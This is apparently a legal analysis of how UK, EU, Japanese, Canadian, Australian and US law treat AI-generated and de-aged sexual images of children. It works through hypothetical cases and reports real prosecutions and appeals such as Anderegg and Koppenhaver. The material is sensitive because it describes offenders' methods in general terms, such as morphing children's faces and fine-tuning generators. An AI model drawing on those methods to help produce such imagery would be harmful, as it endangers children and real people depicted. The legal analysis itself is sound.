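| 3. Adult survivor shown as the child in the abuse images | Pseudo-photograph | Yes | No |
| 4. Celebrity who is still a child | Pseudo-photograph | Yes | No, if the figure looks like a child |
| 5. Wholly synthetic child | Pseudo-photograph | Yes | There is no such person |
| 6. Real adult who looks young | Genuine photograph | No, if the evidence shows she was an adult | Yes |
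| Comparison: the singer shown at 30 | Pseudo-photograph | No | No |

Cases 1 and 2 get the same answer because the source photographs are irrelevant to the test. The two images of Olivia, made the day before and the day after her 18th birthday, also get the same answer. The original recordings of her abuse remain photographs of a child because she was a child at the time.

In Case 4, where someone uses a generator to make a famous fifteen-year-old look 25, the figure would not give the impression of a child, even though the real person is one. The impression rule extends the Act to figures who merely look like children. The wording is less clear on whether the ordinary definition of a child still covers a real child whom software has aged, so a prosecutor might prefer a charge that concerns the use of a real person's likeness.

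Actual age decides the outcome only in case 6, and only while the picture remains a photograph. If a 25-year-old woman sells sexual pictures of herself and uses an AI filter to look fourteen, the result may be a pseudo-photograph. If it is, neither her age nor her consent would be a defence.

A caption giving the singer's real age does not change the result either, because the impression of age has to come from the image. The caption might matter more in a borderline case, although the prosecution would still have to persuade the jury.

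### Pictures that do not look like photographs

Drawings, cartoons and obviously computer-made figures generally fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which expressly includes imaginary people. An image counts as one of a child if that is the impression or predominant impression it conveys, even if some of the physical characteristics "are not those of a child". This test is nearly the same as the 1978 one but slightly broader, since it can also cover a childlike figure with an animal's ears.

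The 2009 offence, possession of prohibited images of children, is narrower in other ways. The 1978 Act requires only that the image be indecent. According to the explanatory notes to the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a prohibited image must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal. It must also have content from a statutory list and be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

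The maximum penalties differ. Lawtons' *What are Pseudo Photographs & Images Charges?*, a law firm's guide, gives ten years' imprisonment for making or circulating images under the 1978 Act. Simple possession of a photograph or pseudo-photograph carries up to five years under a separate Act from 1988, and possession of a prohibited image carries up to three. A realistic picture and a cartoon of the singer as a child can therefore lead to very different sentences.

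Index on Censorship's *Free Speech & The Law* (2020) notes that "photograph" in the 1978 Act includes tracings of photographs. The full definition also covers other images derived from all or part of a photograph, and the impression test applies to them too. If someone traced a concert photograph of the singer and turned her into a cartoon child, the more serious 1978 Act could apply, even though the result looks like a drawing.

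It is harder to say whether a generated cartoon "derives" from photographs. If the user gave the software one photograph to alter, the link is clear. But a model trained on hundreds of pictures of the singer may produce a cartoon that matches none of them. Lawyers could dispute whether that cartoon derives from the pictures, much as Benn's readers might dispute when a material connection becomes too weak to count. The question doesn't matter for realistic images, because they are pseudo-photographs anyway.

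### Adults who look or act under 16

Until recently, these laws did not cover genuine photographs of adults, however young they looked. New offences that came into force in England and Wales on 6 November 2026 change this for some pornography. According to the Ministry of Justice's guidance page *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), they cover explicit and realistic images of sexual activity between at least two people if a reasonable person would think that at least one of them is under 16, or is pretending to be.

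The maximum sentence is three years in prison for possession and five for publication. Anyone who already had such images had to delete them before the offences took effect.

The Ministry of Justice says the offences address pornography that risks normalising conduct such as child sexual abuse. This is the argument about effects on viewers, for which the evidence is weak, and the ministry uses it to justify banning some images of consenting adults. A film of the performer in case 6 can be illegal to possess even if she is 25, signed a contract and can prove her age.

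The offences have limits that protect some young-looking adults. The age threshold is 16, so a woman who might pass for 17 is outside them. Pictures of one person alone are also excluded. Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026) quotes a further limit, that nobody counts as pretending to be under 16 if it is "fanciful" that they really are. This may exclude a 28-year-old in a school uniform who plainly looks 28, though the courts will have to decide how obvious the pretence must be.

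Consent also plays a small role. A person who took part in the act has a defence if they meet certain other conditions. One condition, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), is that they shared the image only with the other participants. The defence therefore protects couples who film themselves, but not a performer who sells the film.

PCB Byrne also say that the offences cover AI images if a reasonable person would think they show real people. This coverage adds little for the singer, the former child actor and the survivor, because the 1978 Act already covers realistic images of figures who look like children and carries higher penalties. The new offences matter mainly for genuine photographs and films.

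### Sentencing and the real child

A jury can convict without knowing who is in the picture, but a judge deciding the sentence may want to know whether a child was hurt. In *R v Oliver* (2002), the Court of Appeal said judges should generally treat pseudo-photographs as less serious than photographs of real children. It allowed exceptions, such as a grotesque image that nobody could have produced by photography. The court made that distinction when most computer-made images were crude. Later sentencing guidelines for England and Wales classify images mainly by the sexual activity shown, and they list factors that can increase a sentence, including that the offender knew the child or that the images involve many different victims.

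In the New Zealand case *Noble* (2026), which concerned children's faces on adult bodies, the court called the offending less serious than depictions of actual abuse. New Zealand's classification law bans publications that promote or support the sexual exploitation of children, or tend to do so, even if no one abused the child shown.

The comparison in *Noble* is really between images that record an actual assault and images that do not, rather than between identity and appearance. The children were real and recognisable, and the use of their faces fully wronged them in that respect, but the images did not record an assault. The same distinction would make the singer's image less serious than a recording of abuse. It fits a survivor's image badly, because the maker of that image draws on a recording of abuse. A judge who reduced a sentence simply because software had made the final picture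 would miss this difference between cases 1 and 3.

A de-aged image of an adult can still be a serious offence, even though an image made through a real assault is worse. A court could give a longer sentence because of the singer's distress, even though the prosecution did not have to prove that distress to convict.

### Intimate images of adults

The singer's lack of consent matters in the offences about intimate images. In England and Wales, sharing a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state without that person's consent is an offence. On its wording, this can cover a sexual deepfake of the singer at 30, and also one of her at ten if the image still appears to show her. The younger the figure looks, the more easily a defendant can argue that it does not appear to be her.

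Creating such an image is also an offence. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* reports that the Act's new offences came into force on 6 February 2026. They concern "purported" intimate images, which look like photographs or films of a real person but are wholly or partly fabricated.

The offence's heading refers to images of adults, and its definition seems to require that the image itself appear to show an adult. If so, the offence covers someone who makes an image of the singer at 30 but not someone who makes an image of her at ten. The second maker has still committed the more serious offence under the 1978 Act, but that offence makes no reference to the real person depicted, and her consent would be no defence.

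This arrangement only partly fits the two-wrongs position. If the creation offence does not apply once the figure looks like a child, a conviction for making the de-aged image covers only one of the two wrongs. The sharing offence can partly cover the other when the maker sends the image to someone.

### Offences aimed at image generators

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence covers both a model file and a subscription site. The maximum sentence is five years' imprisonment.

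Whether a tool is illegal depends on apparent age, because the section defines the images by reference to the 1978 and 2009 Acts. The section covers a model built to show the singer as a child on the same terms as one built to invent children. Scotland's parallel section uses a narrower definition, limited to photographs and pseudo-photographs, so it would not cover a tool made only for cartoons.

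The offence also depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. A model of the singer built for ordinary portraits does not obviously become an illegal tool because a stranger later uses it to de-age her, though the stranger still commits the offence of making the image. Hawkins and colleagues could infer a model's purpose only from its name and labels. Investigators may have to rely on similar evidence, along with the maker's messages and the training images.

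People accused of possessing or supplying a tool have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Internet services that only store users' files are protected if they did not know about the tool and remove it promptly once they learn of it. Company directors and managers can be personally liable if they consented to the company's offence or connived at it.

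The same Act widens the existing ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to include advice on creating these images. It also creates an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, of running or moderating an internet service in order to facilitate child sexual exploitation.

It is less certain that section 72 was in force by December 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection page records that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, but under section 255 most provisions start only when a minister makes regulations. A law firm briefing, DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that only certain provisions started on 29 June. In late August, the official text still marked section 72 as not in force. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* summarised a Ministry of Justice notice about four sections that had started, and section 72 was not one of them. The start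 of section 72 could have been announced separately, but these sources give no reason to think that the offence was in force.

The Free Press Journal wrote in 2026 that the government had "made it illegal" to adapt an AI model to create abuse material. Parliament had passed the offence, but that did not bring it into force. Making the images was already illegal, whichever tool someone used.

A parallel set of offences covers "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, announces guidance for police on these tools. The offences are aimed at the use of real people's likenesses, whereas section 72 is aimed at sexual images of figures who look like children. If a single tool could do both, its maker's purpose would affect which offence applied.

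### Wording in other countries and treaties

Canada and Australia also cover the singer's image without requiring a real child, though their tests differ in detail.

| Law | How it describes the person | Is a real child required? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1978 Act (pseudo-photographs) | The predominant impression is of a child | No |
| Canada, Criminal Code | "is or is depicted as being" under 18 | No |
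| Australia, federal Criminal Code | "is, or appears to be" under 18 | No |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | A minor, a person appearing to be one, or a realistic image representing one | No, but states may opt out of the last two |
| EU directive, 2011 | A child, a person appearing to be one, or a realistic image of one | No, but states may make exceptions |
| Japan, child pornography law | A real child | Yes |

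In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the offence could cover imaginary people and that age should be judged objectively, by whether a reasonable observer would see the person as under 18. Canadian law also makes it difficult for producers to rely on a performer's real age. A producer who claims he believed she was an adult must have taken all reasonable steps both to check her age and to ensure that the picture did not depict her as a child.

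In *Sharpe*, the court created an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps only for personal use. The judges were thinking of private writing and drawings, which they treated as close to private thought. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to a realistic image made with a company's generator or with a model that others trained. The issue resembles Öhman's puzzle about private deepfakes, except that here the court accepted that a picture nobody else sees may deserve protection.

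Australian federal law covers both a person and "a representation of a person", and requires that reasonable people find the material offensive in all the circumstances. Australian courts have read such wording broadly. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a court in New South Wales held that child characters from an animated comedy could count as persons. The singer's image fits the wording much more easily, because the figure in it looks like an actual child.

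The Budapest Convention lets a state reserve the right not to apply its provisions on people who appear to be minors and on realistic images. If a state uses both reservations, only material that shows a minor is covered, and a defendant could have a serious argument based on the singer's actual age. The 2024 UN Convention against Cybercrime similarly lets a state limit the offence to material that represents an "existing person". The singer exists, but she is an adult, and the convention describes the material as representing a person under 18. Lawyers applying that option to a de-aged adult would have to decide whether the "person" is the singer or the child she appears to be.

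### The European Union

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law. Its definition of "child pornography" covers material that shows "any person appearing to be a child" and, separately, realistic images of a child. States may make exceptions to both.

The first exception concerns a person who appears to be a child but was in fact at least 18 "at the time of depiction". It is obviously meant to exempt case 6, a photograph of an adult who looks young. Read literally, it might also cover the singer, who was 34 when someone depicted her. A prosecutor would answer that the exception does not apply to realistic images of a child, and that hers is one. That is probably the better reading, but the argument shows how actual age can still matter in a law that starts from appearance.

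States may also exempt realistic images that someone produces and keeps solely for private use, provided there is no risk of dissemination and the maker did not use material showing a real child, or a person who appears to be one, in the defined sexual ways. Whether an image qualifies therefore depends partly on its source material. An image of a survivor made from recordings of her abuse cannot qualify, but images of the singer made from concert photographs, or of the former child actor made from a family film, might qualify in a country that uses the exemption.

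The second condition is difficult to apply to AI-generated images because a generator's training data may include actual CSAM. Few generated images would qualify if a court treated everything in the training data as material "used" to produce each picture, but many more could if it considered only what the user supplied. The directive predates today's generators, and its wording does not settle which reading is correct.

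The European Commission proposed replacing the directive in February 2024, and the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2025. The private-use exemption was disputed, and in 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation was still urging the EU to act on AI imagery. Removing the exemption would matter most for cases 1, 2 and 5, because the exemption never protected images made from recordings of abuse. National laws based on the 2011 wording would continue to apply until member states wrote any new directive into their own law.

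The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM from 2 December 2026. The first ban protects real people's likenesses and the second concerns the sexual depiction of children, so a system for de-aging celebrities into sexual images could raise both concerns. The Act is aimed at providers and users of AI systems, so prosecutors who find such an image on someone's computer will still depend on national criminal law.

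### Japan's requirement of a real child

Japanese law requires more than the appearance of a child. In January 2020, Japan's Supreme Court decided a case about computer graphics that a man had made from photographs of a real girl, published decades earlier. The court held that child pornography must depict a real child, so an invented child does not count. But it also held that the person depicted need not still be under 18 when someone makes the new image.

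This separates the first two cases, which UK law treats alike. A realistic image of a former child actor, made from her childhood photographs, could qualify because it depicts a real child, even though she is now 40. An image of an adult survivor made from the recordings could qualify for the same reason. The singer's image probably would not, because its maker worked from photographs of an adult and invented the child's body and face. The result might be different if the maker had used a school photograph of her, even if the finished picture looked the same.

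## United States law, which asks whether a real child was used

US federal law treats the singer and the former child actor differently, much as Japan's Supreme Court does. A sexual image of the actor made from her childhood films can count as child pornography, but one of the singer as a ten-year-old probably can't if its maker used only concert photographs. Prosecutors can still charge the maker, but they must use obscenity law, which gives them less power to prosecute people for what they keep at home.

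The difference comes from the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court lets governments ban child pornography mainly because producers abuse real children to make it. A ban on material made without a real child needs another justification.

### Ferber and Free Speech Coalition

Under the Supreme Court's 1973 test, a work is obscene if it meets three conditions: the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex; it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

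*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who sold two films of children's sexual conduct to an undercover police officer. New York banned such films whether or not they were obscene. The state's highest court struck down the law as too broad, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. A 2026 appeals court opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints, gives the justices' reasons. They reasoned that protecting children from abuse was an exceptionally important aim, that a recording preserved the abuse and its circulation hurt the child again, and that sales gave producers a motive to abuse more children. They also thought such material had almost no value and that a ban was consistent with their earlier decisions.

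All of these reasons except the point about value concern what producers and sellers do to children. The Court suggested that a film-maker who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger, so it treated the young-looking adult in case 6 as a lawful alternative to using a child.

In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct. This standard was close to the UK's "predominant impression" test, which Parliament had adopted two years earlier, and would easily have covered the singer's image.

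In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" wording, which covered images that were not obscene and were made without using a child. It could even have covered a serious film in which an adult actor played a teenager. *Ferber* did not justify banning such material, because that decision rested on how the material was made.

The government offered four other reasons for the ban, which closely resemble today's arguments about AI images:

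| The government's argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Abusers could use virtual images to seduce children | The state can't ban material for adults just because a child might see it |
| The images encourage paedophiles to commit abuse | The government had shown only a remote connection |
| Banning virtual images would help eliminate the market for real ones | If the two were interchangeable, producers would switch to virtual images and avoid the risk of prosecution |
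| Prosecutors can't always prove that a child is real | The state can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

The third answer's prediction looks wrong so far, since convincing synthetic images are now cheap to make but do not seem to have replaced many real ones. The last answer is a matter of principle, so better generators don't refute it, although they make the consequences of following it worse.

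The Court did not rule on the part of the 1996 law covering "morphed" images, in which someone alters innocent pictures of real children to make them sexual. Nobody had challenged that part, but the Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children".

### Three definitions and a defence

Congress rewrote the law in 2003. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, at section 2256(8), now defines child pornography in three ways, none of which requires obscenity:

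- Paragraph (A) covers an image whose production "involves the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". An ordinary recording of abuse is the plainest example.
- Paragraph (B) covers a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is "indistinguishable from", an image of a minor engaging in such conduct.
- Paragraph (C) covers an image that somebody created or altered so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaging in it.

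"Indistinguishable" means an ordinary viewer would conclude that the picture shows an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. It is narrower than "appears to be", but it still depends on appearance. The objection in *Free Speech Coalition* was that the ban covered images made without using a child, and that objection applies however realistic the picture is.

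Congress dealt with this difficulty partly through a defence in section 2252A(c) of the U.S. Code's Title 18. A defendant can show that everyone who took part in the sexual conduct was an adult at the time, which protects people who sell or keep genuine pornography of young-looking performers. Alternatively, he can show that the material "was not produced using any actual minor or minors". The defence applies to both possession and distribution.

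The defendant has to prove this defence. In *Free Speech Coalition* the Court was troubled by an earlier version, because someone who has a picture but did not make it may be unable to find out how it was made. Someone who downloads an AI image from a forum has the same difficulty.

Defendants can't use the defence that no actual minor was used when the image is of an identifiable minor under paragraph (C). A man who puts a neighbour's child's face on an adult performer's body therefore can't defend himself by proving that the child was not present at the shoot.

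### Who counts as an identifiable minor

Section 2256(9) defines an "identifiable minor" as a recognisable real person who was a minor when the image was made, or "whose image as a minor was used" in making it. A birthmark can be enough to make the person recognisable, and prosecutors don't have to prove who the person is.

The singer is recognisable, but she is 34 and every source photograph shows her as an adult. On a plain reading, she is not an identifiable minor, however young the figure looks. The image may still satisfy paragraph (B), because an ordinary viewer could mistake it for a picture of a real ten-year-old. But its maker could point to the concert photographs and argue that he used no actual minor.

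The former child actor is also an adult, but the maker copied her face from films she made at eight, so he used her image as a minor and the definition covers her. Her present age and the innocent content of the films do not matter.

The adult survivor qualifies for the same reason. If the maker altered an actual recording of her abuse, prosecutors could also argue that paragraph (A) covers the new picture, because its production used a minor engaged in sexual conduct. The images of Olivia made before and after her 18th birthday both count, because she was a minor when someone made the first and the second used her image as a minor.

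| Case | Is there an identifiable minor? | Can the defendant argue that no actual minor was used? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adult celebrity shown as a child, from adult photographs | Probably not | Probably |
| 2. Former child actor shown at the age of the old films | Yes | No |
| 3. Adult survivor shown as the child in the abuse images | Yes | No |
| 4. Celebrity who is still a child | Yes | No |
| 5. Wholly synthetic child | No | Probably |
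| 6. Real adult who looks young | No | Yes, with proof of the adult's age |

The answers for cases 1 and 5 assume that training a generator on pictures of children doesn't count as using those children. Courts have not yet settled whether it does.

The federal definition also seems to cover a case that is uncertain in England. If someone makes a sexual image of a famous 15-year-old and uses software to make her look 25, she is still a recognisable person who was a minor when the image was made.

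Cases 1 and 2 are distinct in theory, but the evidence may not show which one applies. A fine-tuned model of a singer who became famous at fifteen might have been trained on three hundred adult photographs and four from her teens. Those four could make her an identifiable minor if a court accepts that the maker "used" them in producing the image, but the finished file may not show that they were in the training data.

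The charge determines who benefits from this uncertainty. To prove that the singer is an identifiable minor, prosecutors have to show beyond reasonable doubt that a childhood picture went into the image. If they charge the image as indistinguishable from a picture of a real minor, the defendant has to show that no minor was used. A defendant who has deleted his training pictures may therefore be safer under the first charge but worse off under the second.

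### Appeals rulings on morphed images

The Supreme Court has not ruled on the provision about identifiable minors, but four federal appeals courts have rejected First Amendment challenges to its use.

In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), a man had put the faces of real girls on the bodies of adult women. He argued that no child had taken part in anything sexual. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction for possession because the girls were recognisable, which put their reputations and emotional well-being at risk.

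*Doe v. Boland* (2012) was a civil case against a lawyer who had altered stock photographs of two girls to create exhibits for people accused of child pornography offences. He hoped to show how hard it was to tell real images from fakes. The Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl, considering that the pictures harmed them despite his unusual purpose.

The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), where the defendant had used his grandchildren's faces. It held that the First Amendment does not protect morphed child pornography, even if the bodies belong to adults.

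In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit reasoned differently. The defendant had put his young half-sister's face on an adult's body and sent her the result. The court declined to treat the picture as automatically unprotected speech, because nobody had sexually abused a child to produce it. It still upheld the conviction under strict scrutiny, which allows the government to restrict protected speech if it has a compelling reason and goes no further than necessary. The court found that protecting the girl from the harm such a picture could cause was a compelling reason.

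Prosecutors still use these laws against people who alter ordinary photographs. The Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) describes a Utah man who had about 20 digitally altered pictures of children aged 12 to 17. He pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography and was sentenced to five years in prison. KSL's *Southern Utah man given 5 years for using AI* reports that an obscenity charge was dropped under his plea agreement.

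All these cases concerned people who were still children when the images were made, so they fit the child celebrity in case 4 better than the former child actor, who is now 40. The statute plainly covers the former child actor too, but the courts relied on harm to a child. A defendant could argue that an adult's distress, however serious, can't justify punishing a picture as child pornography. Prosecutors could reply that he used the image of a child, who could not have agreed to this. The rulings don't settle this question.

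The survivor's case is stronger because *Ferber* applies more directly. Her source images record a crime, and one of the Court's reasons for upholding the ban was that circulating such records harms the person in them.

### Whether training counts as using a minor

Even if the singer's image came only from her concert photographs, the general model behind it probably learned what children look like from pictures of real children. If training on those pictures means the maker used "actual minors", the defence in section 2252A(c) would fail for almost every realistic AI image of a child, including the wholly synthetic one.

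The wording gives some support to a narrower reading, in which altering a child's photograph does not count as using an actual minor. The defence concerns material produced using a *minor*, whereas the definition of an identifiable minor concerns someone whose *image* as a minor was used. Congress seems to have distinguished between using a child and using a child's picture. It also barred the defence in cases about identifiable minors. It would hardly have needed to do so if altering a photograph counted as using an actual minor, because the defence would fail in those cases anyway. This inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes include a rule just to be safe.

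The broader reading is more attractive when the training pictures record abuse. In the *Anderegg* case, two appeals judges noted in a separate opinion that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major training dataset. They suggested that demand for AI-generated images might affect demand for real abuse images to train the models on. Buyers would then be giving producers a motive to abuse children, which was one of the original reasons for banning possession.

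The judges did not decide the point because the government had not raised it and the evidence was too thin. It would be hard to show that a few hundred pictures among billions contributed to a particular image. A prosecutor would have an easier case against someone who had deliberately fine-tuned a model on abuse recordings, since those recordings would be clearly connected to the model's output.

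If a general model's training data happened to include a school photograph of the singer, prosecutors might argue that someone used her "image as a minor" to create the new picture. On that reading, the difference between cases 1 and 2 would depend on what a company had collected years earlier, which the person making the image could not know. A court may well look for a closer connection, such as a childhood photograph that the maker chose.

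### Obscenity and the Koppenhaver case

Prosecutors can avoid most of these questions by bringing charges over the singer's image under section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers "a visual depiction of any kind" that is obscene and shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The section expressly does not require "that the minor depicted actually exist". The depiction doesn't have to be realistic either, so the section can apply to drawings as well as photographs.

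Obscenity law applies even when the child depicted is invented, so it does not matter that the singer whose face was used is an adult. Jurors must still find the image obscene. That could be hard to establish for a painting or a serious film, but probably not for a realistic sexual image of a singer as a ten-year-old.

The federal offence also requires a connection to interstate or foreign commerce. According to the text published by govinfo, producing the image with materials that had crossed a state or national border is enough, and nearly any computer meets that condition. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three such images and acted promptly to get rid of them or report them.

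The clearest prosecution involving de-aged celebrities took place in Missouri. According to the Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026), the case began on 22 June 2024, when a coffee shop customer reported that another customer, Jeremy Koppenhaver, was trying to make child pornography with AI on the shop's internet connection. Police seized his laptop.

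Investigators found images of real children and obscene images made with AI. Data from the AI images showed that the man under investigation had used an image-generation website to depict female celebrities as minors being sexually abused. The data mattered because a finished picture doesn't always reveal whom its maker meant to show or at what age.

The trial began on 1 June 2026, and the next day the jury took about 50 minutes to convict him on both counts, receiving child pornography and producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse. The department states that all the child pornography on the laptop showed real children. Neither count was specific to the celebrities, and the jury could convict him over the obscene images without proof that any of them had been hurt.

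In October 2026, the court sentenced Koppenhaver to more than 12 years in prison for both counts together, so the term does not show how making de-aged celebrity images would be punished on its own. Receiving child pornography carries five to 20 years for a first offender, and a judge could have imposed the same term for the images of real children alone.

The case shows that a federal jury will convict someone who makes such images, and that prosecutors don't need a childhood photograph of the celebrity to charge him. It doesn't clarify the meaning of "identifiable minor", because an obscenity charge doesn't require one. The department doesn't name the celebrities or describe the source photographs, so some of the images may have resembled case 2 rather than case 1.

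Missouri is in the Eighth Circuit. In that court's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images argued that no real child appeared in them. The court replied that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional. In March, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction, stressing that the picture was a cartoon with no "real looking person" (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). A defendant with a realistic image of a famous singer would have a much less sympathetic case.

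### Keeping an image at home

Obscenity law is weakest when someone keeps a picture at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state could not punish a man merely for possessing obscene films in his house. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend this protection to child pornography, because Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures and destroy the market for abusing them, not to control the owner's thoughts.

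Neither decision dealt with obscene images of a child who doesn't exist, but the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, raised that question. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) sets out the government's allegations. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images. Police traced the account to Anderegg and said they found hundreds of realistic images he had generated on his laptop. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. They conceded that the images didn't show an actual child and couldn't be linked to one.

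In 2025 District Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* and let the other three charges continue. Newser reports that prosecutors appealed on 3 March. A Seventh Circuit panel upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026, in an opinion by Judge John Lee.

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had travelled in interstate commerce. Lee answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly done so too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscenity involving adults. Lee found no such limit, because the decision rested on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

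The government's remaining argument was that obscene virtual images endanger real children enough to justify an exception like the one in *Osborne*. It cited grooming, the normalising of abuse, the market for real material and the difficulty of prosecution, but the Supreme Court had rejected each of these reasons in *Free Speech Coalition*. Lee noted that the Court had left room for stronger evidence connecting virtual images to abuse, but that the government had largely repeated its old arguments.

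The judges reviewed some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive. They cited a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, in which 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence. In 2012, the commission had written that most research did not suggest that viewing child pornography causes sex offences without other risk factors. Like the surveys of people who search for abuse material, the 43.9% figure can't show that the images caused the other conduct.

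After *Anderegg*, the law in the Seventh Circuit looks like this:

| | A real child was used | No real child was used |
|---|---|---|
| Not obscene | The state can ban making, sharing and keeping it | The First Amendment protects it |
| Obscene | The state can ban making, sharing and keeping it | The state can ban making and sharing it, but not merely keeping it at home |

El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil* reports Pfefferkorn's warning that the protection covers only possession at home, not how the material got there. People can still be prosecuted for producing an image, downloading it from someone else or taking it out of the house. Someone who has an AI image has usually either made it or received it, so prosecutors will often have another charge to bring, and Anderegg still faced three.

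It is uncertain how *Anderegg* would apply to the singer. The maker of her image could argue that he used no real child and so has the same right to keep it at home. But the government conceded that Anderegg's images showed nobody real, and it could not concede that about hers. *Stanley* left open other compelling reasons to ban private possession, and a prosecutor might argue that a recognisable woman's interests are one. That argument would be new, because *Osborne* was about protecting children. The former child actor and the survivor are easier cases for prosecutors, who can charge possession of an image of an identifiable minor. *Hotaling* and *Mecham* both upheld such convictions.

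Lee and Judge Joshua Kolar also wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. They pointed out that two justices had warned in 2002 that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a child was real. Justice Clarence Thomas had suggested that the government might then have a compelling reason to regulate a narrow category of otherwise lawful images. Judge Pryor, the third member of the panel, did not join the separate opinion.

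The Seventh Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The Supreme Court has not adopted it nationwide, and a district judge in Ohio had already taken a different view. The Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* reports that a jury convicted Cody Prater in February 2026 of four counts of receiving and possessing material showing real children and obscene AI-generated images. Before the trial, he had challenged the indictment under the First Amendment, but the judge ruled that the amendment did not protect receiving or possessing obscene AI material showing child sexual abuse.

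The two rulings are compatible on receipt, because *Stanley* gave no one a right to obtain obscene material. They seem to conflict on possession, at least if the images were in Prater's home. *Anderegg* would not have bound the Ohio judge even if it had come first, because Ohio is in the Sixth Circuit. An investigator announcing the verdict claimed that the law makes "no distinction" between abuse material with real victims and AI-generated images. That is wrong as a general statement, because prosecutors have to prove obscenity when no real child was used, and in three states they can't punish possession at home even if they prove it.

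### The adult's own protection

None of these offences depends on whether the singer consented, but the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent, including "digital forgeries" made with AI. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that the Act also covers threats to publish and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after learning of it. Free-speech advocates worry that people will misuse the removal process to censor lawful material.

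A sexual deepfake of the singer at 30 is the sort of image Congress had in mind. The de-aged version is less clearly covered, because a digital forgery has to be indistinguishable, to a reasonable person, from an authentic picture of the individual. An image of the singer at ten might pass for a real childhood photograph of her, which would satisfy that test. If the figure looks so young that nobody connects it with her, the offence is harder to prove. The English offence of sharing intimate images raises the same difficulty.

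The Act also does nothing about a picture that its maker keeps to himself.

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries and producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. K99.1 FM's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* reports that he had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images of them. He sent sexual videos of one woman to her colleagues and threatened to circulate images of others unless their mothers sent him nude photographs.

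He also made sexual images using the faces of boys from his community. Those boys seem to be identifiable minors, yet he was convicted of obscenity for these images. Prosecutors may choose a charge for practical reasons, and a guilty plea often reflects a bargain. The obscenity count against Koppenhaver is therefore weak evidence that prosecutors thought de-aged celebrities fell outside the definition of an identifiable minor.

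Strahler was charged over what he did to his adult victims, but Koppenhaver was not charged over what he did to the celebrities. It is not clear that the Act would have helped them, because police seized his laptop almost a year before it became law and he was convicted of receiving and producing images, not publishing them. Federal law recognises a complaint from an adult in the singer's position mainly when someone shares the picture or threatens to.

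### State laws

In *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, Hayes reports, without giving a source, that 46 states had made AI-generated CSAM a crime as of August 2026, while four states and Washington, D.C., had not. Some of these laws might also require an identifiable child or an obscene image, so we can't tell from the count how many would apply to the singer's case.

Missouri's law combines these approaches. Its definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that appear to show children in sexual acts, and its possession offence covers both images of identifiable children and obscene images of minors. A man there who had more than 130 AI-generated images on his phone pleaded guilty in December 2025 and was sentenced to seven years.

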